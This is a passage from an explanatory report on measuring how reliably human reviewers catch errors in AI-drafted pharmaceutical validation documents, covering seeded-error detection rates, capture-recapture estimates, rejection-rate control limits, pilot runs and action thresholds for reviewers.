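A reviewer who finds 17 of 20 seeded errors has an observed detection rate of 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 62 to 97 percent. The risk-based plan for 400 test cases assumed an 85 percent rate for high-risk tests, at which 1.2 of eight errors would escape on average. The reviewer's score is consistent with that assumption but does not confirm it, because the true rate could plausibly be as low as 62 percent, and about three errors would then escape.

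| Seeds found | Detection rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 62–97% |
| 34 of 40 | 85% | 70–94% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 76–91% |

A perfect score is also weak evidence when the test contains few seeded errors. A reviewer whose true detection rate was 95 percent would have just under a 5 percent chance of finding all of 59 seeded errors (0.95⁵⁹). Finding all 59 therefore supports a rate above 95 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the reviewer misses one, the company needs 93 seeded errors in total to support the same claim. If a company requires reviewers to find every critical error but seeds only five, a perfect score supports a rate above only 55 percent with the same confidence.

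These calculations assume that each result is independent. Ten reviewers who each look for the same six errors produce 60 results, but if one of the errors is unusually hard to find, all ten are more likely to miss it. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two people review the same package separately, the company can estimate the total number of errors from the overlap between their findings. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

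Suppose Lena finds 12 errors and Omar finds ten, with eight in common. Omar found eight of Lena's 12, or two-thirds. If Omar finds two-thirds of all errors, and found ten, the package has 15 in total:

12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together they found 14 different errors (12 + 10 − 8), so about one remains.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the package also contains five errors that neither would ever notice, perhaps because neither knows that a database administrator can bypass the LIMS. Lena would still find 12 errors and Omar ten, with eight in common, so the formula would still give 15. The package would actually contain 20 errors, and six of them would remain undetected.

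The estimate can also be too high. If Lena concentrates on data fields and Omar on user permissions, they may have few findings in common even though they have missed little. An estimate based on so few findings is also imprecise. The company should treat an estimate of several remaining errors as a reason to review the package again, but should not treat an estimate of zero as proof that none remain.

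Seeded errors can reveal shared blind spots. Two reviewers who each miss four of the same 20 seeded errors would have about one miss in common if they erred independently. If they miss the same four, the second reviewer caught none of the errors the first missed, and the company should pair each of them with someone who has a different background.

### What routine figures can and cannot show

Most companies already have a rejection rate, the share of AI drafts that reviewers send back. By itself, it cannot distinguish a good model from an inattentive reviewer. The following example has 400 drafts and assumes that reviewers reject no sound ones:

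| | Good model, attentive reviewer | Poor model, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Faulty drafts rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Rejection rate | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty drafts approved | 2 | 32 |
| Seeds found, out of 20 | about 16 | about 4 |

The company can work out which situation it is in only from the last row, because it does not know how many drafts are faulty. Once it has a detection rate, it can estimate that number. If reviewers rejected eight drafts, a detection rate of 80 percent suggests that ten were faulty, while a rate of 20 percent suggests 40. The estimate will be too low if the seeded errors are easier to find than real ones.

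Edit rates have the same weakness, and review times reveal little except the occasional approval that was far too fast. Reviewers' confidence isn't a reliable measure either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

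Reviewers can agree on most drafts even when they reject drafts at random. Two people who each reject a random 2 percent will agree on about 96 percent of all drafts, because they both approve almost everything. A more useful measure is the share of drafts rejected by both reviewers, out of those rejected by at least one.

Errors found after approval are the most direct evidence that review failed, but they come late. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording, for each AI output, what kind of human review it had, how much AI assisted the review, any later defects and their severity, and how long they took to appear. A validation team could record the same facts. It should compare packages of the same age, because people have had little time to find errors in one approved last month. A fall in errors found after approval may also mean that fewer people are looking for them.

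Trends by site, product and model version can expose errors that look plausible individually, as with the classifier that never rated a packaging deviation high. Differences between sites may also come from the reviewers. Katayama, Tsuda and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Proof-of-Concept Study on a Universal Standard Kit* that sites train vial inspectors on their own samples, so what inspectors detect can vary between sites. A company with several sites should therefore use some of the same seeded documents at every site.

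### A parallel run before adoption

Before a company uses an AI drafting tool on a live project, it can run the tool on validation packages it has already finished, as Henrichmann recommends in Henrichmann and O'Connell. The aim is to learn the tool's characteristic mistakes. The same exercise can measure the reviewers:

1. Choose completed packages in which testers or users later found errors, and remove those packages from the examples that the tool can read.
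2. Have the tool draft tests from the original requirements and risk assessments.
3. Give the drafts to reviewers who did not work on the original project.
4. Have two experts compare the reviewed drafts with the original tests and settle each difference from the requirements, without assuming that the old test was right.
5. Record which AI errors the reviewers found and which they missed.

This gives the company a detection rate for real AI errors, and the company then seeds later sets with the errors reviewers missed. It may also expose a serious gap in an old validation package. If the system it covers is still in use, the company has to open a deviation. Henrichmann warns that pilots often drift into routine use without change control, so the plan should include an end date.

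For a deviation classifier, the company also needs a human baseline, because the "no decrease" rule in draft Annex 22 compares the model with the process it replaces. The company could take 300 old deviations, including 100 that an expert panel considers major, and have analysts rate them without seeing the original ratings or the AI's.

Suppose the analysts recognise 90 of the major deviations and the model recognises 92. Those totals could result from six deviations that only the model recognised and four that only the analysts did. A split of six to four could easily be due to chance, so the company cannot conclude that the model is better, or even that it is no worse.

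The company should then have a comparable group of analysts rate the same deviations while seeing the model's proposals, because that is how they will work. If this group recognises only 85, the new process performs worse than the old one, even though the model did well on its own.

### When should a result trigger action?

The company should set its thresholds before it sees any results. The following values are examples, and a company would adjust them to its own risks:

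| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A reviewer misses a critical seed. | Discuss it the same week, and re-examine recent approvals for the same kind of error. |
| A reviewer finds fewer than 17 of the last 20 seeds. | Add a second reviewer to that person's high-risk drafts, then test again with new seeds. |
| The reviewer fails again. | Stop that person from reviewing alone, and re-examine high-risk approvals since the last pass. |
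| A reviewer rejects more than 10 percent of sound drafts. | Check whether the instructions or the requirements are unclear. |
| The team's detection rate is below the rate assumed in the risk assessment. | Test the AI more thoroughly or reduce the number of drafts per reviewer. |
| The rejection rate moves outside its usual range. | Run a seeded set before deciding whether the model or the reviewers have changed. |

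With a pass mark of 17, a reviewer who finds 90 percent of errors in the long run will fail about 13 percent of the time, and one who finds 70 percent will pass about 11 percent of the time. Because a single result can be misleading, a first failure should lead to extra support and another test, and only a second failure should lead to restrictions.

Vial inspection offers a model for the last row. Manufacturers often set an action limit at the average rejection rate plus three standard deviations, according to Shabushnig. Document review needs a lower limit too, because a sudden fall in rejections may mean that reviewers have stopped reading. If packages of 400 drafts average 5 percent rejections and vary only by chance, limits three standard deviations either side of the average would be about 1.7 and 8.3 percent.

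### Will people game the test or resent it?

Reviewers could pass the answers to colleagues or reject anything doubtful. Using new seeded errors in each session makes it harder to share answers, and the limit on false rejections discourages reviewers from rejecting too much. Managers can also game the programme by choosing easy errors and reporting a 98 percent detection rate, so the quality unit should choose the seeded errors and report their difficulty with every score. For vial inspection, ISPE recommends keeping the defect library and test sets under change control. The same control here would also reveal an unannounced switch to easier errors.

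Reviewers' trust is harder to protect because some will see seeded errors as a trap. The company cannot honestly promise that results will have no consequences, since it has to stop people who repeatedly miss critical errors from reviewing alone. But it can promise to keep scores out of pay decisions, show individual results only to the reviewer and the programme's owner, and give managers only team figures. Reviewers may also accept the programme more readily if they contribute errors they once missed for use as seeds.

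The most serious objection is that seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones, so a good score could create false confidence. A company can check this by comparing its seeded results with what experts find in approved documents. Suppose reviewers find 90 percent of the seeded errors. In a package of real drafts, they reject 12 faulty ones, but a full second review finds eight more that they approved. They caught at most 60 percent of the faulty drafts, so the seeded errors are too easy and the company should use the lower figure in its risk assessment.

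Drug and device companies do not seem to have published how often their reviewers catch errors in AI-drafted validation documents, although some may have unpublished figures. AI developers offer little to compare with. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that these companies only sporadically disclose how they delegate work and review to AI, and that each uses its own measures. A company that starts a seeded-error programme will therefore have to judge its first results against its own risk assessment rather than an industry average.
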